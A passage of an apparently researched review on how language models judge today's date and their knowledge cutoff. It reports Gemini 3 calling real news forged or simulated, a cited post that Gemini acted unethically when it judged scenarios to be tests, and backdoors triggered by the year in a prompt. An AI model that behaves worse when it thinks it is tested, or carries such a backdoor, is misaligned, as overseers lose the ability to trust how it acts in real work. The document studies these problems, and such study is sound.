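The Qwen models were right about only 38 to 40 per cent of the facts they claimed to know, which is too few under any reasonable reading of "know". Overclaiming is a clearer error than underclaiming, which caution can explain. Qian and colleagues still give more attention to GPT-5's underclaiming because it is the greater danger for backtests.

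The claim rate may also depend on how a question words the option to decline. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded 75 per cent. They abstained 20 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent when an added line limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 per cent changed the abstention rate by less than one point.

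FinDendro's own questions show a smaller effect. Changing the wording from Recall to Predict raised the claim rate from 20 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o and from 48 to 63 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5's rate rose only from 38 to 39 per cent, so the Recall wording does not explain its underclaiming. Qian and colleagues asked each question only once, and acknowledge that free-form statements of knowledge might give different results.

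### The effect of a declared past date

The dated questions test another common safeguard, telling the model to answer as if it were living before the event. The table compares them with the Predict questions, which are otherwise identical.

| Model | Claims to know, no date → past date | Correct, no date → past date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
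| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% → 53% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% → 45% | 38% → 41% |

For GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, adding the date removed nearly all claims of prior knowledge but did not change accuracy. It would be unfair to count these denials as false self-reports, because the instruction asks the model to answer as it would have on 31 May 2023, when nobody knew June's inflation. Saying "I do not know the outcome" therefore follows the instruction. The models followed it when choosing a label but not when choosing a value. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead claimed to know more outcomes with the date than without it.

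A model may be unable to do better, because it would have to set aside something it remembers and work out what it would have predicted without that memory. Crane and colleagues likewise found signs that later figures influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates even when they told the model to ignore those figures.

The labels would mislead anyone who relied on them in a backtest. With a declared date, GPT-5 labelled 99 per cent of its answers about events before its knowledge boundary as predictions, and 82 per cent of those were correct. Its accuracy was 39 per cent for events after the boundary, where it had to make real forecasts.

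## Two internal notions of the current year

Giving GPT-5 a past date changed its stated knowledge but barely affected its accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar separation in the year a model treats as the present, which they measured in two ways, from verb tense and by asking for the year directly. In the OLMo 2 models, which they studied most closely, the two measures agreed to within a year. But when the researchers tried to change that year, usually only one measure changed.

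### A year inferred from verb tense

A person who reads "In 1960 there" expects "was" or "were" to come next, and after "In 2060 there" the same person expects "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues put a range of years into this phrase and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of five words. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense. They grouped "is" and "are" with "will", because a sentence beginning "In 2025 there is" may well go on to mention an election scheduled for later that year. The associative current year is the first year *y* for which

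*P*(was or were | "In *y* there") < *P*(is, are or will | "In *y* there").

The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Year in the phrase | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 2022 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2023 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2024 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The past tense is more probable than the future tense for 2022 but not for 2023, so the associative current year is 2023. This measure doesn't require the model to state a year. In each of 13 base models, the five words together received over 90 per cent of the probability on average, so the measure leaves out little. The same switch from past to future appeared with six other phrases, such as "In the magic show in 2023, there magically".

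The researchers also tried sentences with the verb before the year, comparing "The party was fun in 2023" with "The party is fun in 2023". The probabilities of both versions rose towards the end of the training data and then dropped sharply. This is weaker evidence that the model has a notion of the present, because training text may mention later years less often, whatever the tense.

### Verb tense as an estimate of the training cutoff

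Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the associative year of each of the 13 base models with the end of its training data. They also estimated the month by adding a month to the phrase, as in "In January 2023 there".

| Models | Training data ends | Associative year | Associative month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (three sizes), GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 or 2020 | May 2020 to January 2021 |
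| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |

The associative year was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, which was not meant to date the end of all the data. The monthly version did slightly better than the yearly one, at 0.75 years, despite missing by 61 months for OLMo 2 7B. That model accounts for more than half of the monthly version's total error, and the other 12 models were off by less than five months on average. The probabilities of past and future tense may have stayed close together for several years in OLMo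 2 7B, in which case a small fluctuation could move the point where they cross a long way.

These 13 models have only two cutoff years, 2020 and 2023. Guessing 2023 for every model would give an average error of 1.15 years, so an error of 0.85 years is less impressive than it sounds. The method also separates the two groups, which is better evidence for it. All five models with data up to 2020 had an associative year of 2019 or 2020, and the other eight had one between 2021 and 2024.

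### Where the associative year comes from

Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 models in two stages, first on a large body of general web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality mixture. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled the data from each stage and counted how often each of the five verbs followed the exact phrase "In [year] there". They also counted, more loosely, how often the verbs and years occurred in the same sentence. Applying the definition of the associative year to these counts gives the year that the text implies.

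| Source | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' associative years changed when the data changed and stayed fairly stable within each stage and throughout post-training, as one would expect if the models learned the year from the text. People writing in 2015 refer to 2018 in the future tense, while people writing in 2020 use the past tense. The year at which the future tense becomes more common than the past tense therefore depends on when people wrote the text in the collection.

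A model also needs to represent years in order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) finds that even very simple models can learn to do this. It studies word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and are learned only from how often words occur near each other. The embeddings of years form a smooth curve in chronological order. The paper derives this shape mathematically from the fact that how often two years occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are, and it finds similar curves in large language models. A model can therefore represent years in order without any notion of the current year.

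### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten prompts, rounded to the nearest year. Base models get unfinished text such as "Today, the year is", and post-trained models get questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" Other prompts ask for a story that starts with the current year, or ask what day of the week Valentine's Day falls on.

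As an invented example, suppose that a model gives 2016 in response to eight prompts and 1991 in response to the other two. The declarative year is

(8 × 2016 + 2 × 1991) / 10 = 2011,

which is not a year that the model ever gave. The standard deviation of 10 years shows that the average means little. Something like this happened with OLMo 2 1B before post-training.

| Stage of OLMo 2 1B | Declarative year | Standard deviation, years | Probability of the year given |
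|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, stage 1 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4% |
| Pre-training, stage 2 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 0 | 60% |

OLMo 2 7B gave 2016 after both stages of pre-training and 2023 after fine-tuning. The later steps of post-training barely changed the answers. The base models thus had a fairly definite associative year while their stated year still depended on the wording of the prompt.

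### Fine-tuning on altered years

To find out why the stated year settles on 2023, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B with altered data. They used the examples from Tülu 3, Ai2's openly published post-training programme (*Tulu 3*, 2024). The most frequent year in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data is 2023.

With unaltered data, the retrained model answered 2023 to every prompt. The researchers then removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more. A model trained on the remaining 76 per cent of the data answered 2021 to nine prompts and gave no year for the tenth. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but not to produce 2023. The new model also gave its answer a lower probability, 19 per cent compared with 47.5 per cent for the model trained on unaltered data. It is unclear why the new model answered 2021. Names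 and events in the remaining examples could have suggested a period, or the model could have learned the year in pre-training.

In another eight versions, the researchers shifted every four-digit number in the data up or down by a constant. Adding 200, for example, turned 2023 into 2223. Seven of the resulting models stated exactly the shifted year, and the eighth stated 2030 instead of 2029. This is strong evidence that the years in fine-tuning examples determine the year a model states.

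Fine-tuning data may also help explain why models state the wrong cutoff. Examples that mention 2021 often enough might have led gpt-oss-120b to give September 2021 as its cutoff, even without the deliberate caution that Pęzik and colleagues consider as a cause. The Tülu experiments do not test this directly because they changed only the current year.

Fine-tuning data can also change which year's facts a model uses. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, an older and unrelated set of questions, the year its answers matched best moved from 2019 to 2017. They suspect that the age of the information in that set caused the shift. A developer who reuses old examples could make a model more out of date in the same way, without changing its pre-training text.

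### Swapping one year for another inside the model

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in these lists that encodes the year. For example, suppose OLMo 2 7B processes "In 1960, there" in one run and "In 2060, there" in another. The researchers copy the second run's position along the chosen direction into the first run and change nothing else. If the direction encodes the year, the model's predicted next word should switch from "was" to "will".

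They searched algorithmically for such a direction, using 20,480 pairs of prompts containing years from 1000 to 4000, and tested the results on 1,024 other pairs. They found directions that worked on the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. Several controls suggest that the effect is real.

| What the researchers changed | How often the swap gave the intended tense |
|---|---|
| Used a random direction | 14% |
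| Used a model with random weights | 0% |
| Took the value from a word such as "Amsterdam" | Mostly 0%, at most 46% |
| Took the value from a number in a sum, such as 1789 | Over 90% in early layers, much less in later ones |

The 14 per cent is the share of pairs whose tense was not supposed to change, so the random direction had no effect. The result for sums suggests that, in the early layers, the direction represents any number that looks like a year.

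A successful swap along a direction does not prove that the model normally uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in which a swap produces the expected output by activating a usually dormant part of the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They set the output of part of the model to zero, at one token and across five layers at a time, and measured how much the tense probabilities changed. The largest changes came from early layers at the year and late layers at the final token. These results are consistent with the model processing the year first and later using it to choose a verb, but they don't confirm that it uses the swapped direction to do so.

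The swap also concerns the year in the sentence, not the current year, and shows how "1960" leads to "was". The researchers did not find a separate representation of today's date that they could change while leaving the sentence alone. There may be none, in which case the associative current year is only the point at which a learned link between years and verbs switches tense.

Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this mechanism to the way models recall facts. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a year in the prompt affects recall in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, a model should complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with Real Madrid, but with Juventus if the year is 2020. The researchers blocked the flow of information between particular tokens and found that information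 about the year passes to the player's name in the early and middle layers, and also directly to the final token from the middle layers on. They selected facts for which the model had answered correctly for different years, so their results describe how successful recall works and don't measure how often recall succeeds.

### The search for a pathway to the stated year

The researchers used the same zeroing method on the declarative task, again with OLMo 2 7B. They tried four wordings: "What is the date today?", "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and "Current year:". They put worked examples before each one to get the model to reply with a year, and measured how much the model's preference for the first three digits, such as "202", changed.

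The results were fairly consistent within one wording, but different tokens and layers mattered when the wording changed. The most influential token was often the first in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to attend heavily to the first token of any text. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism and does not rely on the pathway that produces the associative year.

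These experiments found no shared pathway, but one may still exist. The associative prompts all have the same structure and contain the year that determines the answer, so it is clear where to look for a pathway. This is harder with the declarative prompts, which vary in structure and do not contain the answer. The model also appears to be the base version, which did not yet state a consistent year, so the experiments would have missed a pathway that develops during fine-tuning.

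### Giving the year in the system prompt

The easiest way to update a model's current year is to state it in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the line "The current year is [year]" with every year from 1900 to 2250. They tested a standard fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B and one they had fine-tuned with the line "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt.

| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Declarative year correct | Associative year correct |
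|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |

The second model stated the right year far more often, and its average error fell from 6.82 to 0.45 years, so fine-tuning had taught it to use the line. Its verb tense hardly changed. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model stated 1988 but had an associative year of 2022, meaning it still used the past tense for 2021.

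The associative year looks almost immovable partly because of the choice of target years. The 1.7 per cent is six matches out of 351 target years. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must be among those 12 target years. It was therefore right for half the targets in this range, although some matches may just be the model's default. A developer is much more likely to need a shift of a year or two than one to 1900 or 2250.

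The results for larger and newer models are mixed. Besides OLMo 2 7B, the researchers tested nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families.

| Model | Declarative year correct | Associative year correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
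| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen3.5 4B and 9B show the split most clearly, since they always stated the year in the prompt but almost never adjusted their verb tense to it. Qwen3.5 27B, however, had exactly the right associative year for 187 of the 351 targets, most of which must have been far from its default. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B got the associative year right more often than the declarative one. As van Adrichem and colleagues correctly say, prompting does not reliably change the associative year, but it clearly can in some models, and model size does not predict which ones.

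The models may also have ignored the prompt less often than the low declarative scores suggest. The declarative year is an average of ten answers, so one answer more than five years off is enough to make it wrong. The researchers did not report these models' average errors, which would show whether Gemma 3 27B usually missed by one year or by a hundred.

### Retraining and editing the weights

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to change both years in the weights of OLMo 2 1B, by fine-tuning on shifted years and by directly editing a small part of the weights with two methods. They applied ROME, which changes a single fact, to the statement "The current year is", and MEMIT, which changes many associations at once, to links between years and verb tenses in phrases such as "In 2030 she". Each cell in the table gives the declarative year followed by the associative year.

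| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
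| 2058 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

The two edits separate the two notions of the current year more clearly than any other result in the study. Each edit changed the year it targeted and left the other almost unchanged. However, the edit to verb tense used examples from 80 per cent of the years between the original current year and the target. It may have corrected the tense year by year, which would not require the model to have a single notion of the present.

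Fine-tuning on shifted years brought both internal notions of the current year to within a year of the target when the target was 2029 or 2041. When the target was 2058, the associative year reached 2050, although the researchers write that it falls back to about 2020 for targets beyond 2041.

None of the backward shifts moved the associative year below 2020. This may be because most dated sentences in the fine-tuning data are about the past. Adding 35 to the years turns "In 2010 there was" into "In 2045 there was", which teaches the model to use the past tense for a future year. Subtracting 35 gives "In 1975 there was", where the model would have predicted the past tense anyway. Adding 200 moves most of the examples to the 2100s and 2200s and leaves few for the 2030s, so the first switch to the future tense stays where it was. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits all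 eight results.

Another measure, the associative cross-entropy, suggests that the forward shifts did not really make the models treat the target year as the present. It is the average of −log *P*(correct tense) over all years from 1900 to 2250, where the correct tense is past before the target year and future from then on. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave each tense a probability of one half would score 0.69. The models shifted to 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, so they must have strongly preferred the wrong tense for many years. The models with edited verb tense scored 0.10 or less.

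### Text statistics or a belief about today

The associative year may reflect only which verbs usually follow which years. Simple counts of phrases in the training data give nearly the same year as the trained models do, and such counts involve no belief about today's date.

In another experiment that points the same way, Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 Games. A model that treated 2023 as the current year and had learned the date of the Games should use the future tense. Both sizes of OLMo 2 favored the past tense for every event, with or without fine-tuning. The models may not have learned or retrieved the dates. They may also have followed a pattern in ordinary writing, where "During" followed by an event usually introduces something that has already happened.

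A year learned from text statistics could still be a model's working notion of the present, since everything in a base model comes from such statistics. The year would count as one if the model also used it for other purposes, such as calculating a person's age or deciding whether a deadline has passed. The study includes no such tasks, so it cannot show which of the two years, if either, a model would use for them.

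Other evidence suggests that the facts a model gives need not follow its verb tense. Zhao and colleagues added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to questions for Llama 2, along with five examples. The model's score on the answers that were correct in 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.4 out of 100, almost as much as with fine-tuning. Stating a year can thus greatly change the facts a model gives, but a similar line in a system prompt barely affected the verb tense of OLMo 2 1B. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and put the year in different positions.

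It is also unclear how far the split extends to other models, because the fine-tuning and weight-editing experiments used only OLMo 2 1B and the searches for internal mechanisms used only OLMo 2 7B. Without any intervention, the declarative and associative years were both 2023 in the 1B model, and 2023 and 2024 respectively in the 7B model. The two years may be this close because the pre-training and fine-tuning data both lead to about the same year. If a developer fine-tuned a new base model on example conversations from several years earlier, the two could differ more, even without intervention.

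Even without such a mismatch, many models receive a date that their training data does not cover. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have the current date in their system prompt, and the gap between that date and their training data grows as long as people use them.

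## Reasoning from the wrong current date

A model can be wrong about when its knowledge ends, as gpt-oss-120b is when it gives September 2021. It can also treat the date its knowledge ends as today's date. Suppose a model's training data ends in April 2026 and someone uses it in February 2027. If the model gives April 2026 as both its cutoff and today's date, it has the cutoff right but the current date wrong. If it gives October 2025 as its cutoff but gets the current date from its system prompt, only the cutoff is wrong.

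The second mistake can do more harm in a conversation, because it makes events that happened after the cutoff seem to be in the future.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early, according to the news report *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (Storyboard18, 2025). By his account, when he told the model that the year was 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he gave it recent articles and images, it replied that he had made them with generative AI and listed small details in Google Image thumbnails as signs of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he switched it on, the model looked up the date and agreed with him.

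Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the date the model argued for came from Google, and the incident is weaker evidence of what date a model defaults to when it isn't given one.

However, users of the released version reported similar behaviour even when the prompt gave the right date. Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about AI, then read the summary of its reasoning that Google displays. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The reasoning treated this as a future date, the newsletter as fiction, and GPT-5, then three months old, as a model that might not exist. The edits showed no sign of this.

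In February 2026 another user asked Gemini 3 who led the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had described the news results as possible "alternate reality or satire". When the same user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model leaned towards treating the question as a request for predictions and searched for scheduled events.

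These are informal observations by people who noticed something odd, so they can't show how often it happens. The February user also found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time and text on the hypothetical.

Gemini 2.5 had the same problem before Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a user describes how the model dismissed timestamps from 2025 as probably the result of a faulty computer clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised for its error but kept reasoning from the wrong date, writing that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

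### Why more evidence may not help

A model that starts from the wrong date can reject good evidence without making any further mistake. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a claim:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false).

In an example with invented numbers, one model assumes that the present is the end of its training data and assigns a 1 per cent probability to the date being November 2025. Another allows for the time since its training and assigns 60 per cent. Both then read a news article dated November 2025 and treat such an article as 20 times as likely if it is November 2025 as if it is not. The first model's odds become 1/99 × 20, or about 0.2, a probability of 17 per cent. The second model's odds become 60/40 × 20, or 30, a probability of 97 per cent.

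Nine more articles from the same user might have little effect on the first model, because someone who fakes one article can fake ten. Search results are better evidence because the user doesn't control them, which may be why search settled the question for Karpathy. But a model that treats the situation as a possible test can dismiss search results too, as Gemini 3 did in February when it called them simulated in its reasoning.

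Blair suspects that Gemini 3 is quick to conclude it is being tested because Google trained it too heavily on tests. Another user wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document are meant to take control of a model. Nobody in these discussions tested either idea. Both are compatible with the model assuming the wrong date, which would make ordinary news seem strange and in need of explanation.

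A model that mistakes real work for fiction might also take less care over it. *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini sometimes acted unethically in test scenarios while its reasoning described them as simulated or fictional. It contrasts this with evidence from Anthropic that Claude misbehaved less when it mentioned being in a test. The Gemini scenarios really were artificial, so it is still a conjecture that a wrong date could lead a model to behave worse in real work.

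### What a model should infer without a clock

A model with no date in its input can still make a sensible estimate:

estimated date = estimated cutoff + delay until release + time already in service.

A model's release always comes after its knowledge cutoff, because the developer has to finish training and test the model first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's page about the model, dates the release to 3 September, four months later. For GPT-5.5, Sulat, a site that lists AI models, gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025, between four and five months before that model's release.

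The time in service depends on when the conversation takes place. If people use a model evenly over one year, the average conversation happens six months after release. The last column of the table adds those six months to the delay.

| Model | Vendor-stated cutoff | Release | Delay in months | Average use, months after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 | 10 |
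| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reliable knowledge | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all training data | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 | 9 |

A reasonable guess for the current date is therefore 10 to 14 months after the end of a model's reliable knowledge. The guess should be later for open-weight models, which people can keep on their own computers for years. For gpt-oss-120b, which was released after a 14-month delay, the gap averages 20 months over even a single year of use.

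For Astra, the estimate is about the beginning of March 2027. Only the first four months of its first year in service fall in 2026, so if it had to name a year, 2027 would be the better answer, even though its training data contains nothing written in that year. For Sol, released in the middle of the year, the two years are about equally likely, so a range would be a better answer.

A model would have to learn the usual delay from text about earlier models. Paleka and colleagues point out that delays have become shorter, so the model might overestimate its own delay and guess a date a few months too late. That error is smaller than the one it would make by assuming no delay.

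Estimating the cutoff is harder. Li and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge of finance starts to decline after October 2025 and reaches a low level in June 2026. If such a model judged its cutoff by how much it knew about each month, it could pick a date up to eight months too early. It should lean towards the later end of that range, because training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff.

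The estimate is a starting point, and any good clue to the date in the conversation should replace it. A timestamp a few months after the cutoff, like the one Gemini 2.5 attributed to an error in the computer's clock, is to be expected.

### Errors that add up

If a model estimates the current date by counting forward from its self-reported cutoff, an early cutoff makes the estimate worse. OpenAI dates the release of gpt-oss-120b to August 2025, and Pęzik and colleagues give the same month for Grok-4. The midpoint of each model's first year in service is therefore February 2026. The table shows how far behind that date each model's estimate would be under three ways of reasoning. For Grok-4's self-reported cutoff, it uses November 2023, the later of the two months that Pęzik and colleagues give.

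| How the model arrives at today's date | gpt-oss-120b | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the vendor-stated cutoff as today | 20 months behind | 15 months behind |
| Takes its self-reported cutoff as today | 53 months behind | 27 months behind |
| Adds the right delay and six months to its self-reported cutoff | 33 months behind | 12 months behind |

In the last row, gpt-oss-120b reasons correctly about the time since its training but still arrives at May 2023, an error of 33 months that comes entirely from its wrong cutoff. In the middle row, it also reasons incorrectly about the time since its training, and the two mistakes together put its date more than four years behind the actual one.

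These are calculations rather than measurements because Pęzik and colleagues asked each model for its cutoff but not for today's date. A model may not derive either date from the other. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, for example, OLMo 2 learned its stated year from the years in its fine-tuning examples.

### Outdated standards and searches without dates

A wrong date can also spoil an answer that mentions no date. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 70B's answer about lead in factory workers' blood, which relied on US thresholds they call outdated and left out a newer European limit. But a European limit does not replace an American one, so whether the model applied the wrong standard depends on where the factory is. The European limit also came two months after Meta's cutoff for the model, so the training data could not have included it.

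The model could have warned the user that limits on lead exposure might have changed since its training. A model that treats its cutoff as the current date has no reason to include such a warning, because it does not account for the time that has passed.

Law offers a cleaner test because each version of a statute has a date. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recite articles of Chinese law as they stood in a given year, using 13 amended versions from 2000 to 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on both older and newer ones. Using the wrong version can change the outcome of a case. For example, the 2009 and 2023 versions of Article 74 of the Criminal Law lead to opposite conclusions about probation on the same facts.

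Fan and colleagues attribute the peak to the models' training cutoffs. This explanation doesn't fit all the models they studied, which include GPT-4o mini, with an official cutoff of October 2023, and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose financial knowledge runs into 2024. The peak could instead reflect how often each version of a law occurs in the training data. In either case, the models tended to answer according to the law of one period even though the question named another.

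Search does not automatically correct a wrong assumption about the date, because the model writes the query. Fan and colleagues found that existing search agents produced between 97 and 227 queries with a time constraint, compared with 502 for an agent they had trained on questions from different periods. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may not search at all if it fails to identify that a question depends on the date.

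### Putting the date in the system prompt

The usual remedy is for the software to insert today's date before each conversation, which takes one line. The model then doesn't have to estimate the date by counting forward from its self-reported cutoff, so that cutoff matters less.

The best measurements are of how often models repeat the year they are given. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, some models always repeated it and others did so less than a third of the time. Training OLMo 2 1B with a line stating the year made it far more reliable. Most of the years tested were far from the present, which makes the untrained version look worse than it would be in ordinary use. In the eight cases the paper lists individually, the untrained version gave the right year for 2017 and 2029 and missed 1988 by four years.

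But asking a model to repeat a date is a weak test of whether it uses the date. Most of these models hardly changed their verb tense to match the year in the prompt. Gemini 3 treated Blair's newsletter as fiction even though its prompt contained the correct date, 18 November 2025, which it could presumably have repeated. A better test would give a model the date and then ask for someone's age, whether a deadline has passed, or which of two software versions is current. It would also check whether the model accepts true news from after its cutoff.

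A prompt can also contain the wrong date. Karpathy suspected that his early version of Gemini 3 had an outdated prompt, and users suspect that one also explains why GPT-5.4 reports a June 2024 cutoff. Attackers can exploit a model that changes its behaviour according to the year in the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite research on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) that use the current year as the trigger.

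One user who discussed the Gemini 3 reports suggested that developers teach a model that its knowledge will at some point be months out of date, and that search results will then surprise it as news would surprise a person who had spent those months in a cave. This seems a sensible addition to the date line, because Gemini 3 had the date but no reason to find it plausible. The user gave no test results.

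### Search as a remedy

Search can supply both the date and the missing facts, but it also returns old pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) measures how much outdated documents reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 per cent of the questions correctly when given only the correct documents, and 64.6 per cent when outdated documents were included as distractors. The percentages imply a set of 144 questions, so the model got nine fewer right with the outdated documents, as did Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

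Other distractors did more harm. A mixture of naturally occurring ones reduced GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy to 55.6 per cent, and adversarial ones reduced it to 43.1 or 34.0 per cent, depending on the type. Filtering the documents beforehand recovered some of the accuracy lost to adversarial distractors but none of the accuracy lost to outdated pages. An old page may be hard to filter out because it was accurate when written and looks like a good source.

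Web search can also bias answers towards the present. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about statutes and found that search improved many answers. But when the right answer was the law before an amendment, models with search did substantially better on recent questions than on older ones. The study attributes this to search engines favouring fresh pages, which leads them to return the current statute even when the question concerns an earlier one. This bias may help a user who wants today's law, but it may give a lawyer with a case from 2010 the wrong rule.

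Both studies of law favour a collection of statutes with dates attached. In Fan and colleagues' system, each article carries the dates between which it was in force. The system extracts a date from the question, discards every version that was not valid then, and ranks the rest by relevance. When the question contains a date, the system does not have to rely on the model to identify the current version, but it still needs the current date for a question without one, such as whether a sentence allows probation.

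## Instructions to answer as of an earlier date

Fan and colleagues' system can discard every statute that postdates a question, but removing later facts from a model's weights is harder. Researchers who want an answer as of an earlier date often just ask the model for one. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) give this example: "Assume you are an AI with a knowledge cutoff of December 31, 2020."

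Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date also tests whether its stated cutoff determines which knowledge it uses. If it did, a model that accepted an earlier cutoff would stop using later facts. In FinDendro, which covers only economic figures, GPT-5 stopped claiming to know outcomes when the prompt declared a past date, but its accuracy barely changed. Other studies use historical events, word meanings and forecasts, but they can't show whether a model treats the new cutoff as its real one or only role-plays it.

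### Direct facts and their consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote two versions of the instruction and tested them on three kinds of question. Of the questions, 675 are about direct facts, such as the name of the US president, which should be Joe Biden with a cutoff in 2022. Another 303 are about word meanings, such as that of "TikTok", which in about 2010 meant the sound of a clock. The other 689 are about the consequences of later events. For example, with a cutoff in 2018, a model should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody knew then that a pandemic would delay them until 2021.

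On average, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on 82.5 per cent of the direct facts, 70.0 per cent of the word meanings and only 19.2 per cent of the consequences. The result for word meanings is weaker than it looks, because a definition counted as a success if the instruction moved it at all closer to the old meaning, and a random change would do that about half the time.

In tests of the first version of the instruction, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, did much better on consequences.

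| Model | Direct facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 75% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 90% | 57% | 48% |

The questions about facts and consequences had two options, one correct today and one correct at the cutoff, and a model succeeded by switching to the second. It could do this without ignoring anything it knew. For example, a model that knows the pandemic began after 2018 can use that knowledge to choose 2020. The high scores therefore show that a model can pick the answer that was correct at a given date, which is easier than forecasting as if the later events were unknown.

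### Having the model restate its cutoff

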